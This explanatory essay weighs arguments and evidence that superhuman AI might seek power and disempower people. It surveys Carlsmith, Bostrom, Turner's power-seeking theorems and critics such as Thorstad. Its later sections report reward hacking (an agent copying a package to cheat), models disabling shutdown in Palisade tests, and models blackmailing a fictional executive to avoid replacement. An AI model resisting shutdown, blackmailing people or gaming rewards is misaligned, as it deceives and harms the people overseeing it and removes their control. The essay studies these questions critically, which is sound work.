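# The risk that superhuman AI competes with people for resources and control, and whether the public fears it too little

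## What is the danger, and who warns of it?

Some AI researchers believe that AI systems more capable than people could take control of the world from us, and that humanity might not survive. The idea is nearly as old as the computer, but for decades mostly philosophers and a few mathematicians discussed it. It reached a wide public in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to warn about it. Hinton is a computer scientist whose work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

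Hinton often explains the danger with a tiger. He told CBS News in April 2025 that people today are like someone with a "really cute tiger cub", who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. He was still using the comparison in September 2026, according to the headline of NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* (2026). A grown tiger can overpower its owner, so the owner's safety depends on what the tiger wants, and playing with the cub reveals little about that. Hinton offers the comparison as a way to grasp the problem "emotionally", but it has an obvious gap as an argument because nobody designs a tiger. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) raised the same objection to a similar comparison, that people are to AI as chimpanzees are to people. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will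 shape much of the process that produces AI.

The grown tiger stands for superhuman AI, or superintelligence, which would clearly outperform the best people at nearly all intellectual work, including planning, research and persuasion. Nobody has built it yet. The worry is mainly about agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal instead of only answering a question. An agent's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake, and its instrumental goals are those it pursues because they help it achieve the final goal. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's example of an AI given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would understand that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to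 live in. But Hinton is also concerned that staying in operation and having more control are instrumental goals that help with almost any task, however well the agent understands it. Even a benevolent superintelligence, he said, might often "take control away from us because that's the way to get stuff done".

Hinton has other worries about AI besides a takeover. A dictator could give an AI murderous goals, or a government could use it for mass surveillance. AI could also put large numbers of people out of work. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hinton once played down this risk but now fears it. In all of these cases the AI does what somebody asked, whereas in a takeover it would act against the wishes of its makers and users.

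Ordinary accidents such as plane crashes and reactor meltdowns can do terrible damage, but Carlsmith calls them "passive": nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not actively resist the cleanup. A virus comes closer to an active threat because it spreads itself, but it has no plan. An AI seeks power when it tries to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom of action beyond what its task or its owners allow. Such an AI would notice attempts to stop it and work around them, so Carlsmith considers power-seeking the most likely way for unintended AI behaviour to end in a catastrophe. A faulty system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its present position permits, and people can switch it off.

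A takeover does not have to mean extinction. AI takeover means that AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes. Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to decide their own future, whether or not anyone kills them. Carlsmith notes that AI systems could gain control largely by peaceful means, for instance by selling goods and services that everybody wants. They would not need to hate anyone, and killing people would be useful to them only if people stood in the way or competed for the same resources. Hinton has described an outcome in which AI keeps people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not".

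### How developers make a model

The programmer of a payroll system can point to the line that calculates the tax, but nobody can do this with a modern AI model. It is a neural network, a huge collection of numbers (often hundreds of billions) that determine what comes out when text goes in. Developers write a learning algorithm and choose the data, and the algorithm sets the numbers. It gives the network a passage of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of such corrections, the network can write fluently about most things that people have written about.

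The model is then trained further, much of it through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader scores the attempt. The grader may be a person, a set of automatic checks or another model. The algorithm then adjusts the model's numbers to make behaviour that earned a high score more likely. Developers build frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time, in roughly this way.

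Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its results, however it gets them. A model asked to repair a program can earn a high score by fixing it or, unless the grader notices, by tampering with the checks. Researchers call getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend reward hacking. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects some older examples. One team wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top. The system learned to stand the red brick on end. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Both are small cases of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended.

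No line in a finished model states its goal. Hinton told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that people had designed only the learning algorithm, and that this was "a bit like designing the principle of evolution". *The Problem* quotes the remark. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the subject for two decades, whose researchers describe AI systems as "grown" and not designed. Developers have learned a good deal by studying the activity inside networks, but they cannot yet reliably tell from it what a model is pursuing, so they depend heavily on watching how the model behaves. A model that behaves well in a test may have the aims its developers hoped for, or it may have learned that good behaviour scores well in tests. MIRI's researchers compare this to judging whether a candidate would abuse power by how they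 play a board game when they know they are being watched.

Thorstad thinks this picture relies too much on examples from primitive systems. A language model trained on most areas of human knowledge can easily explain why hoarding keys misses the point of the game, and he expects such misunderstandings to become rarer as models improve. MIRI replies, in effect, that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes. Thorstad is right that models have this understanding, and it does weaken the old examples. But a model can understand what its developers want and still pursue something else, and neither side can determine how often this happens without studying real models.

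### The argument in six steps

Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the case for worry into premises that a reader can accept or reject one at a time. His argument concerns a system that outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, strategy or persuasion, which is a lower bar than superhuman AI. The system also makes plans and carries them out, using a model of the world good enough to predict what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. Its behaviour only has to resemble planning closely enough that we can predict it by treating it as planning, so the system doesn't need feelings or an inner life.

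Each step assumes the ones before it. The labels are Thorstad's.

1. Possibility. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. Carlsmith asked about the period up to 2070, but the argument does not depend on the date.
2. Incentives. Companies and governments have strong reasons to build and use them. Translation and many other tasks may not need an agent that plans, but planning makes a system more useful, and it may also emerge by itself when developers train for other skills.
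3. Alignment difficulty. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway.
4. Power-seeking. Some of the systems in use run into situations in which they do seek power, with large effects. Carlsmith's yardstick is more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
5. Disempowerment. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
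6. Catastrophe. This loss is an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be.

Carlsmith's argument does not depend on two ideas that people often take to be essential: that AI will improve overnight, and that one system will dominate the world. Many systems could each take a little power instead.

Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Some reject the first because they doubt that anyone can build machines this capable. Thorstad also has doubts about that step, but his 2026 paper challenges the two middle ones, alignment difficulty and power-seeking. He grants that power would help with many goals, but argues that this doesn't imply AI systems would pursue it to the point of disempowering everyone. Others question whether disempowerment in its worst form would happen. A few philosophers deny the last step, for instance because the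 AI systems that replaced us might be wiser than we are. Critics who agree that the fear is misplaced can therefore disagree about whether the machines will stay weak or become powerful but well behaved.

Carlsmith is careful about the fifth step, pointing out that a system that seeks power may not get it, because it would face monitoring, rival systems, and other AI that works for people. Early failures might also lead to product recalls, new laws and treaties. On the sixth step, he objects to people losing power to systems that have escaped human control, but he does not assume that people should hold power forever.

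### From Turing to the 2023 statement

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, the computing pioneer Alan Turing (1951) supposed that thinking machines were possible. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He ended the talk there and did not explain why the machines would want control.

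I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been the statistician on Turing's wartime code-breaking team, explained how quickly it might happen. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he described an "ultraintelligent" machine that would surpass people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion". This process, in which AI systems build their successors faster and faster, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell us how to control it.

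Neither of them said why a machine would resist control, but Stephen Omohundro (2008) gave a reason in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that a system with harmless goals can still be harmful, because sufficiently advanced AI of any design will have certain drives "unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to many more readers.

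Hinton, who spent his career building neural networks, came to this concern late. He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but by the spring of 2023 he no longer did. One reason was that many copies of a model can run at once and share what they learn. When one copy learns something, "all the others know it", whereas a person has to teach another person slowly. He left Google partly because of his age, 75, and partly to speak without ties to a large company. That May he told a conference that an AI able to set its own subgoals would quickly realise that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Omohundro had made much the same point fifteen years earlier.

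On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most capable models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. The statement showed that prominent people in the field took the risk of extinction seriously, but it does not mention AI taking control, and someone who worried only about terrorists using AI to make a pathogen could also have signed it.

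The scientists have since made more specific demands. According to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026), Hinton, Bengio and about 400 others called in October 2026 for a global body to decide how securely developers must contain any AI model capable of hacking, and to keep a record of escapes.

### Who believes what today

MIRI's researchers are the most pessimistic. They expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction if it is built with anything like present methods, and they want governments to halt its development.

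Hinton thinks people could still do a good deal to prevent the worst. He wants governments to have independent evaluators test AI models, and he likens regulation to a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. He also favours slowing down, according to Kennedy (2026) in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

Anthropic's leaders warn of the danger and keep building AI because, they say, China might otherwise develop superhuman AI first. But they have also called for slower development of frontier models, and OpenAI and SpaceX have supported this.

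In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the habit of treating it as a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani now argue that AI will transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change, and that making society more resilient is the most neglected defence.

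Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, says all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong, but he agrees that AI companies should not release systems they cannot control.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the terms of the debate. In her view, "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since 1956 and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Similar scepticism is common on the political left. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) criticises the left for mocking AI when it should be preparing for it.

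## Why would an AI seek resources and control if nobody asked it to?

No developer sets out to build an AI that wants control, so a takeover would require an AI to start wanting it for some other reason. The drives that Omohundro described in 2008 would be one such reason. Whatever goal a system has, it will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, has more resources, gets better at planning and keeps the same goal.

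Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence is that some things would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, resources, keeping one's present goals, better thinking and better technology. His best-known example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't make paperclips once it is off. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal to making as few paperclips as possible, because fewer would then be made. More steel, factories and money would help it make more. An AI that wanted only to prove theorems would have many of the same reasons. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that most of the things on such lists are ways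 of having more power.

Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. If that is right, we can't count on a very intelligent AI to see that making paperclips is pointless. But even if we have no idea what its final goal will be, we can make a fair guess at its intermediate goals.

In Hinton's version of the argument, an agent with a long task has to break it into smaller ones. An agent asked to organise a conference has to find a hall, invite speakers and sell tickets, and it would be of little use if you had to list these subgoals for it. Most of them matter only to that task, since a hall doesn't help with repairing a program. But a bigger budget, access to more accounts and fewer people able to block its actions would help with both tasks and nearly any other. That is why Hinton singles out control among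 the subgoals, and why his argument doesn't need a strange final goal like making paperclips.

### A small case

These arguments are informal, and they leave open how many goals are "many". A small example makes the claim more exact. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, for example a random number between 0 and 1. Ties have probability zero, so each outcome has a 1 in 4 chance of having the highest value. Staying on gives access to three of the outcomes, so it is best with probability 3 in 4.

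If staying on leads to n outcomes instead of three, the probability that staying on is the best choice is n/(n+1). That is 1/2 for one outcome, 9/10 for nine and 99/100 for ninety-nine. The agent stays on because the outcome it wants most is probably one it can reach only by staying on, not because it values being on.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built a general theory out of this kind of reasoning. They define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, on average over many possible goals, if it always chose the best action. In symbols:

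POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from position s on, and R(s) is the reward for being at s, which it can no longer influence. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much later rewards count for the agent. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If we draw each value in the small case uniformly from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the position with three choices has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. An action seeks power in this sense if it leads to a position with more power.

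Turner and colleagues found a way to avoid the strong assumption that every value is drawn independently. Their argument can start from any goal, such as one that gives shutdown a value of 9 and the other three outcomes 5, 3 and 1. Shutdown is the best outcome for an agent with this goal. But there are 24 ways to assign the same four numbers to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 9 in only 6 of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the remaining 18.

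The general theorem concerns two choices, one of which leads to a larger set of options that contains a copy of the smaller set. For every goal, at least as many rearrangements of the values it gives to outcomes favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If a goal favours the smaller set, swapping the values of that set's outcomes with the values of their copies in the larger set produces a goal that favours the larger set. Each goal that favours the smaller set therefore has its own partner that favours the larger one.

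The video game Pac-Man illustrates what this means for shutdown. When a ghost catches the player, the game stops on one final screen, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of different situations. For most ways of assigning rewards to those situations, the best strategy is to avoid the ghosts, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

The result about shutdown holds for an agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run. An agent that maximizes only its reward in the next moment gains nothing from keeping its options open. It would compare being off with the moment just after it stays on, and if its values were random, it would be equally likely to prefer either.

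### What the theorem assumes

The 3 in 4 figure comes from treating all goals, or all rearrangements of a goal, as equally likely, but developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that AI designers usually try to specify a good goal, and that the theorem doesn't account for this. They added that it may still be hard to find goals that don't reward harmful kinds of power-seeking.

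The theorem also assumes an optimal agent, which always makes the best possible choice, in a world with a finite number of states that the agent can see completely. No trained system is like that. Even systems that play a complicated game better than any person rarely play it perfectly. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to hold more widely, and conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they proved neither claim. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) partly filled this gap. It showed that similar tendencies appear in agents that choose partly at random or learn from experience, provided that somebody can redirect the agent towards different outcomes by changing its goal or some other setting.

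Turner has since sharply criticised how people use this work. In 2023 he wrote that his original results were correct in their narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to making AI safe. His main reason was that they treat the reward in reinforcement learning as the agent's goal, when it only determines how training adjusts the network. The trained network may have a different goal, or no consistent goal. We therefore can't work out what share of trained systems will seek power by counting the reward functions that favour it. Turner regrets the thousands of hours he spent on such theorems, though he thinks the 2022 paper has some chance of applying to real agents.

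His criticism doesn't refute the small case. An agent that does have a goal, and plans how to achieve it, still has more options if it stays on. But the 3 in 4 figure isn't an estimate of how often a real AI would resist shutdown.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad breaks the step from useful power to disaster into three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
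- Many intelligent agents would pursue power to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Bostrom's definition infers that agents are likely to pursue something from the fact that it would be useful to them, and Thorstad thinks this is a mistake. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He might sometimes compromise on these values, but he would not abandon them for a large sum. An agent with several goals won't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful for one of them, because doing so may harm the others.

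A catastrophe requires much more than some interest in power. Most people want to be paid for their work, but far fewer would seriously harm others to get rich, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. Thorstad doubts that people hold back from this only because they expect to fail, since most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

Thorstad makes a similar point about misalignment. An AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned by the usual definitions, but nobody would need to worry about it. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about people losing power, or value something else so much that it outweighed that loss. He grants that training can go wrong in small ways, but says no known case comes close to misalignment this severe. He concludes that the usual arguments support the claim that power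 is useful but don't establish the claim about catastrophe.

The bank robbery is a good example, but it also supports the other side. Thorstad refrains because he values other people and the law for their own sake, and thinking about the best way to get money gave him no reason to refrain. Defenders of instrumental convergence can therefore accept the example and say that their thesis describes what an agent will do when nothing it values stands in the way. Omohundro's own claim made an exception for drives that designers counteract. The disagreement is then about whether developers can reliably give an AI scruples that hold up when it could gain a great deal of power, and no argument about the usefulness of power can settle that.

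One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorem is that it concerns shutdown and options, and has little to do with ruling anyone. For example, an agent whose goal is to save the whales might want to avoid being shut down and to be in the best possible position to save them.

Another objection is that the same counting can favor harmless outcomes. Suppose we replace shutdown with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a closed network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. Say Dreamland has 27 states, while staying in the real world leads to the three outcomes from before. With random values, the best of the 30 is in Dreamland nine times out of ten. By the reasoning that led agents to avoid shutdown, most of them should now choose Dreamland, and we would have a simple way to make them safe. A defender might reply that a clever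 agent would see that 27 ways of counting sheep are all much the same. But then we can't conclude much from shutdown being only one outcome, since we could describe it as 27. I think this objection succeeds against the counting argument, because the odds depend on how finely we divide the outcomes.

Thorstad also denies that we can predict how a real agent will behave by rearranging its goals. Suppose he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street, and he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives us someone who prefers robbery, but Thorstad was unlikely to become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but would hardly make him more likely to commit one. An AI that learns its values from reasonably good training is in a similar position. This is a fair reply to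 anyone who treats goals as random, but how good the training has to be is a separate question that requires evidence from real systems.

### If we really knew nothing about its desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), another philosopher, Gallow, considers what would follow if an AI's desires were random. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all those it could have, and asks which choices become more likely than others.

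Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the milk.

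Some defenders answer that gaining power would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for us. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't call the downsides small without assuming something about its desires. This reply is only partly convincing, because how long a task takes and how likely it is to fail also depend on ability. Someone who could make a billion dollars in an afternoon would give up much less to do it than most people would.

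Gallow proves that an agent with random desires, facing a single choice between two acts, is as likely to prefer one as the other. Three tendencies appear when there are more options or a series of decisions.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an act with many possible results is an average of many random values, so it is seldom very high. A single value is more often very high (or very low), so an act with one predictable result is more likely to have the highest expected value.

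Sia also tends to keep its present desires, because a future Sia with different desires would often make choices the present one likes less. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. One response on the forum LessWrong is that developers will probably build AI that wants to preserve its goals anyway, since people roughly do and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AI that doesn't.

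Finally, Sia tends to make choices that allow more choices later, for the same reason that staying on is the more likely choice in the small case. But Gallow shows that this is different from protecting its own life. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Roulette offers many more later choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

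It isn't clear that any of these tendencies would lead Sia to get rid of people. People might switch Sia off, which would end its choices, but they also give it decisions it would not otherwise face. A tendency can also make one outcome more likely than another while both remain unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains some truth, but gives at best weak support to his suggestion that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building a superintelligence.

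### What survives

Tarsney gives the fullest reply to these critics, though he concedes a good deal to them. He tries to defend what is right in the thesis without the special assumptions of reinforcement learning. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of decisions and chance events towards a final outcome. Its power is the range of results it can bring about, where a result may be a certain outcome or a gamble over several. If an agent can bring about everything from position A that it could from position B, and something more, then A is at least as good as B whatever the agent wants, and an agent with random goals is more likely to choose A. If the agent can do at least a little better at A whatever it wants, it is practically certain to choose A. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can come close to giving an agent this stronger advantage, because they help with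 so many things.

Survival fits this argument well. If an agent is switched off, the world goes on without it. If it stays on, it can usually get much the same result by doing nothing, and it can do other things too. Information also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it learns, so free information never leaves it worse off. I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect in 1966. Tarsney's argument also avoids the trouble with Dreamland, because it compares what an agent can do in two positions without counting outcomes, and an agent that stays on can still count sheep.

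This argument assumes that the agent cares only about final outcomes. Gallow's Sia may also care about how an outcome came about. It might prefer being switched off to staying on and doing nothing, even if the resulting worlds were otherwise identical. Staying on would then no longer include everything that shutdown offers. Tarsney accepts that an agent could have such preferences, including a strong aversion to seeking power. But he replies that if we know nothing about the agent's desires, we have no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it.

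The larger weakness, as Tarsney himself stresses, is that real choices usually give us some options and take away others, and then it may be impossible to say which choice brings more power. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have to choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

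If the agent is easy to please, so that three outcomes are worth 1 to it and one is worth 0, it should rule out the bad one. Its expected value is then 1, compared with 5/6 if it raises the chance of a good outcome instead. If it is hard to please, so that only one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, it should raise the chance of the good one. Its expected value is then 1/2, compared with 1/3 if it rules out a bad outcome instead. Tarsney uses a general version of this case to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. To know which kind of power an AI would want, we have to know something about its goals.

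Tarsney finds one important exception. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position is better for any goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. An agent with a good chance of getting it would be tempted whatever it wanted, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would badly set back its goals. Today even the most powerful people can't hope for that much power, and seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet private life. He thinks that if advanced AI systems live in a world like ours, with many rivals, the usefulness of power is a relatively weak guide to what they will do. Instrumental convergence is therefore most worrying if one AI becomes much more capable than everyone else, which is also when the fewest people could stop it.

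Power also need not come at other people's expense. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who have some sympathy with the thesis, compare AI systems to nation-states. A state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the welfare of people elsewhere. They think AI systems might likewise want power, but not strongly enough to seek our extinction.

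Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry, so defenders don't need to show that catastrophe is the default outcome. He is right, but his mathematics doesn't establish that probability, and he says he has given no reason to regard the goals of real AI systems as random. Thorstad has shown that the standard arguments don't prove that such systems would go to extremes, which leaves open whether they would. Gallow advises spending less time on armchair reasoning and more on finding out what AI systems actually come to want, if anything.

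## Do real AI systems acquire unwanted goals and seek power?

An AI system can acquire unwanted goals because its developers rewarded the wrong thing during training. Even if they rewarded the right thing, the system may have learned to pursue something else.

The standard example of a wrong reward is an agent that OpenAI trained ten years ago to play a boat-racing game. The game gives players points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward because they assumed that a boat with a high score would also finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and went round in circles hitting them. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, but the agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players did on average. Researchers call the designers' mistake reward misspecification and the agent's use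 of it reward hacking.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses the boat alongside a much newer case, in which an agent had to recreate a software package. The agent got hold of the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. Unlike the boat, it at least suspected that it was cheating. It had first considered whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

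An AI system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a game in which it had to run and jump past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still jump past obstacles, but it ran past the coin to the right-hand end. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score, so the researchers couldn't tell from the score which goal the agent had learned. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels largely fixed the problem, but developers can only make this kind of fix if they anticipate which goals the agent might confuse.

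This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. It is harder to notice than the problem with the boat's reward, which anyone can see after watching for a minute, because the coin agent looks flawless until its situation changes.

### Understanding a wish and sharing it

Thorstad expects failures like these to become rarer as models improve. The boat and coin agents had no general knowledge of the world, whereas any current chatbot could explain what the designers of those agents wanted.

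MIRI's researchers answer that understanding what people want is different from wanting the same thing. A model learns what people want because that knowledge helps it predict text and pass tests. Whether it acts on the knowledge depends on what else training has made it pursue. They compare this with people who know that sex evolved because it leads to children and use contraception anyway, because knowing what evolution selected them for gives them no reason to pursue it.

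But that gives no reason to expect any particular model to ignore what people want. A model that understands a wish is also much easier to train to follow it, because it can represent the goal "do what we meant", which the coin agent could not.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, objects to a different part of MIRI's account. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) takes the danger of AI escaping human control seriously but criticises the assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found them to be far more psychologically complex. Models learn a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing, along with "personas", or characters that they can take on. Amodei therefore worries about somewhat different dangers, such as a model imitating the rebellious AI of science fiction, reasoning its way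 to an extreme moral conclusion, or settling into a persona that seeks power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that having more goals would not reduce a superintelligence's demand for resources. One that wants paperclips and staples has as much use for steel as one that wants only paperclips. If it had a hundred such goals, most would reach a point where further production added little, and nearly all resources would then go to the goal that took longest to reach that point. On this view, the single-minded agent is a simplification, and an agent with many goals would behave in much the same way.

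That works for staples, but not for every motive. Suppose the second thing the agent cares about is keeping its promises, or leaving other people's property alone. This motive rules out some ways of getting steel, as Thorstad's respect for the law rules out robbing a bank, but it doesn't compete with paperclips for the steel itself. The question is then whether models pick up restraining motives like these, and whether the motives hold when a model would gain by breaking them. Amodei's critics also expect a much more capable system to shed its quirks and simply optimise. They may be right, but they are forecasting how systems nobody has built would behave, whereas Amodei is describing models that exist.

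### Testing models with invented stories

Researchers can test this by putting a model in a situation where misbehaving would benefit it. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) did so with 16 models from several companies, giving each a job at a fictional firm and access to the firm's email. In the best-known scenario, the model had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then read that the firm was changing its strategy, that an executive called Kyle would replace the model at five o'clock that afternoon, and that Kyle was having an affair.

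The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over the firm's direction, no model blackmailed anyone. When only the threat of replacement remained, some models still resorted to blackmail, even though they were told that the new model would have the same goal. Their behaviour in that case looks more like self-preservation than an attempt to protect the goal of helping American industry.

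Anthropic had written the story so that blackmail was nearly the only way for the model to protect its goal or its position, and said it knew of no such case in real use. Another result makes the percentages hard to interpret. When Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. Models may behave worse when they think nobody is checking. But because the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, a model already inclined to blackmail Kyle may instead have been more likely to write that the situation was real.

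Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a test closer to the theory's off-switch scenario. Models were given a series of simple maths problems. After the third, the model was told that requesting the next one would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

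In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the model had resisted shutdown because its instructions conflicted. It had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it couldn't do both. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority even if problems remained unsolved, the resistance disappeared. So most of the original result came from unclear instructions. Palisade then tried more models and wordings. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown despite explicit instructions not to, and in one set-up the rate reached 97 per cent.

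The DeepMind result doesn't really contradict instrumental convergence, since o3 resisted when a shutdown would have left its task unfinished. Rajamanoharan and Nanda showed that, in this case, one clear sentence was enough to outweigh that motive. This is good news about those models, but the protection depends on someone including the sentence.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compares this research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and observers took this for a new compound word. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers. The Institute's researchers think work on scheming has similar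 problems. It relies on striking anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as wanting or deceiving before establishing that they do.

The criticism is only partly fair. Anthropic's blackmail study did have control conditions, and they mattered. But the criticism is right about the headline numbers. A rate of 96 per cent measures how often a model resorts to blackmail in one scenario that the researchers chose. It can't be converted into the chance that a deployed model will blackmail somebody.

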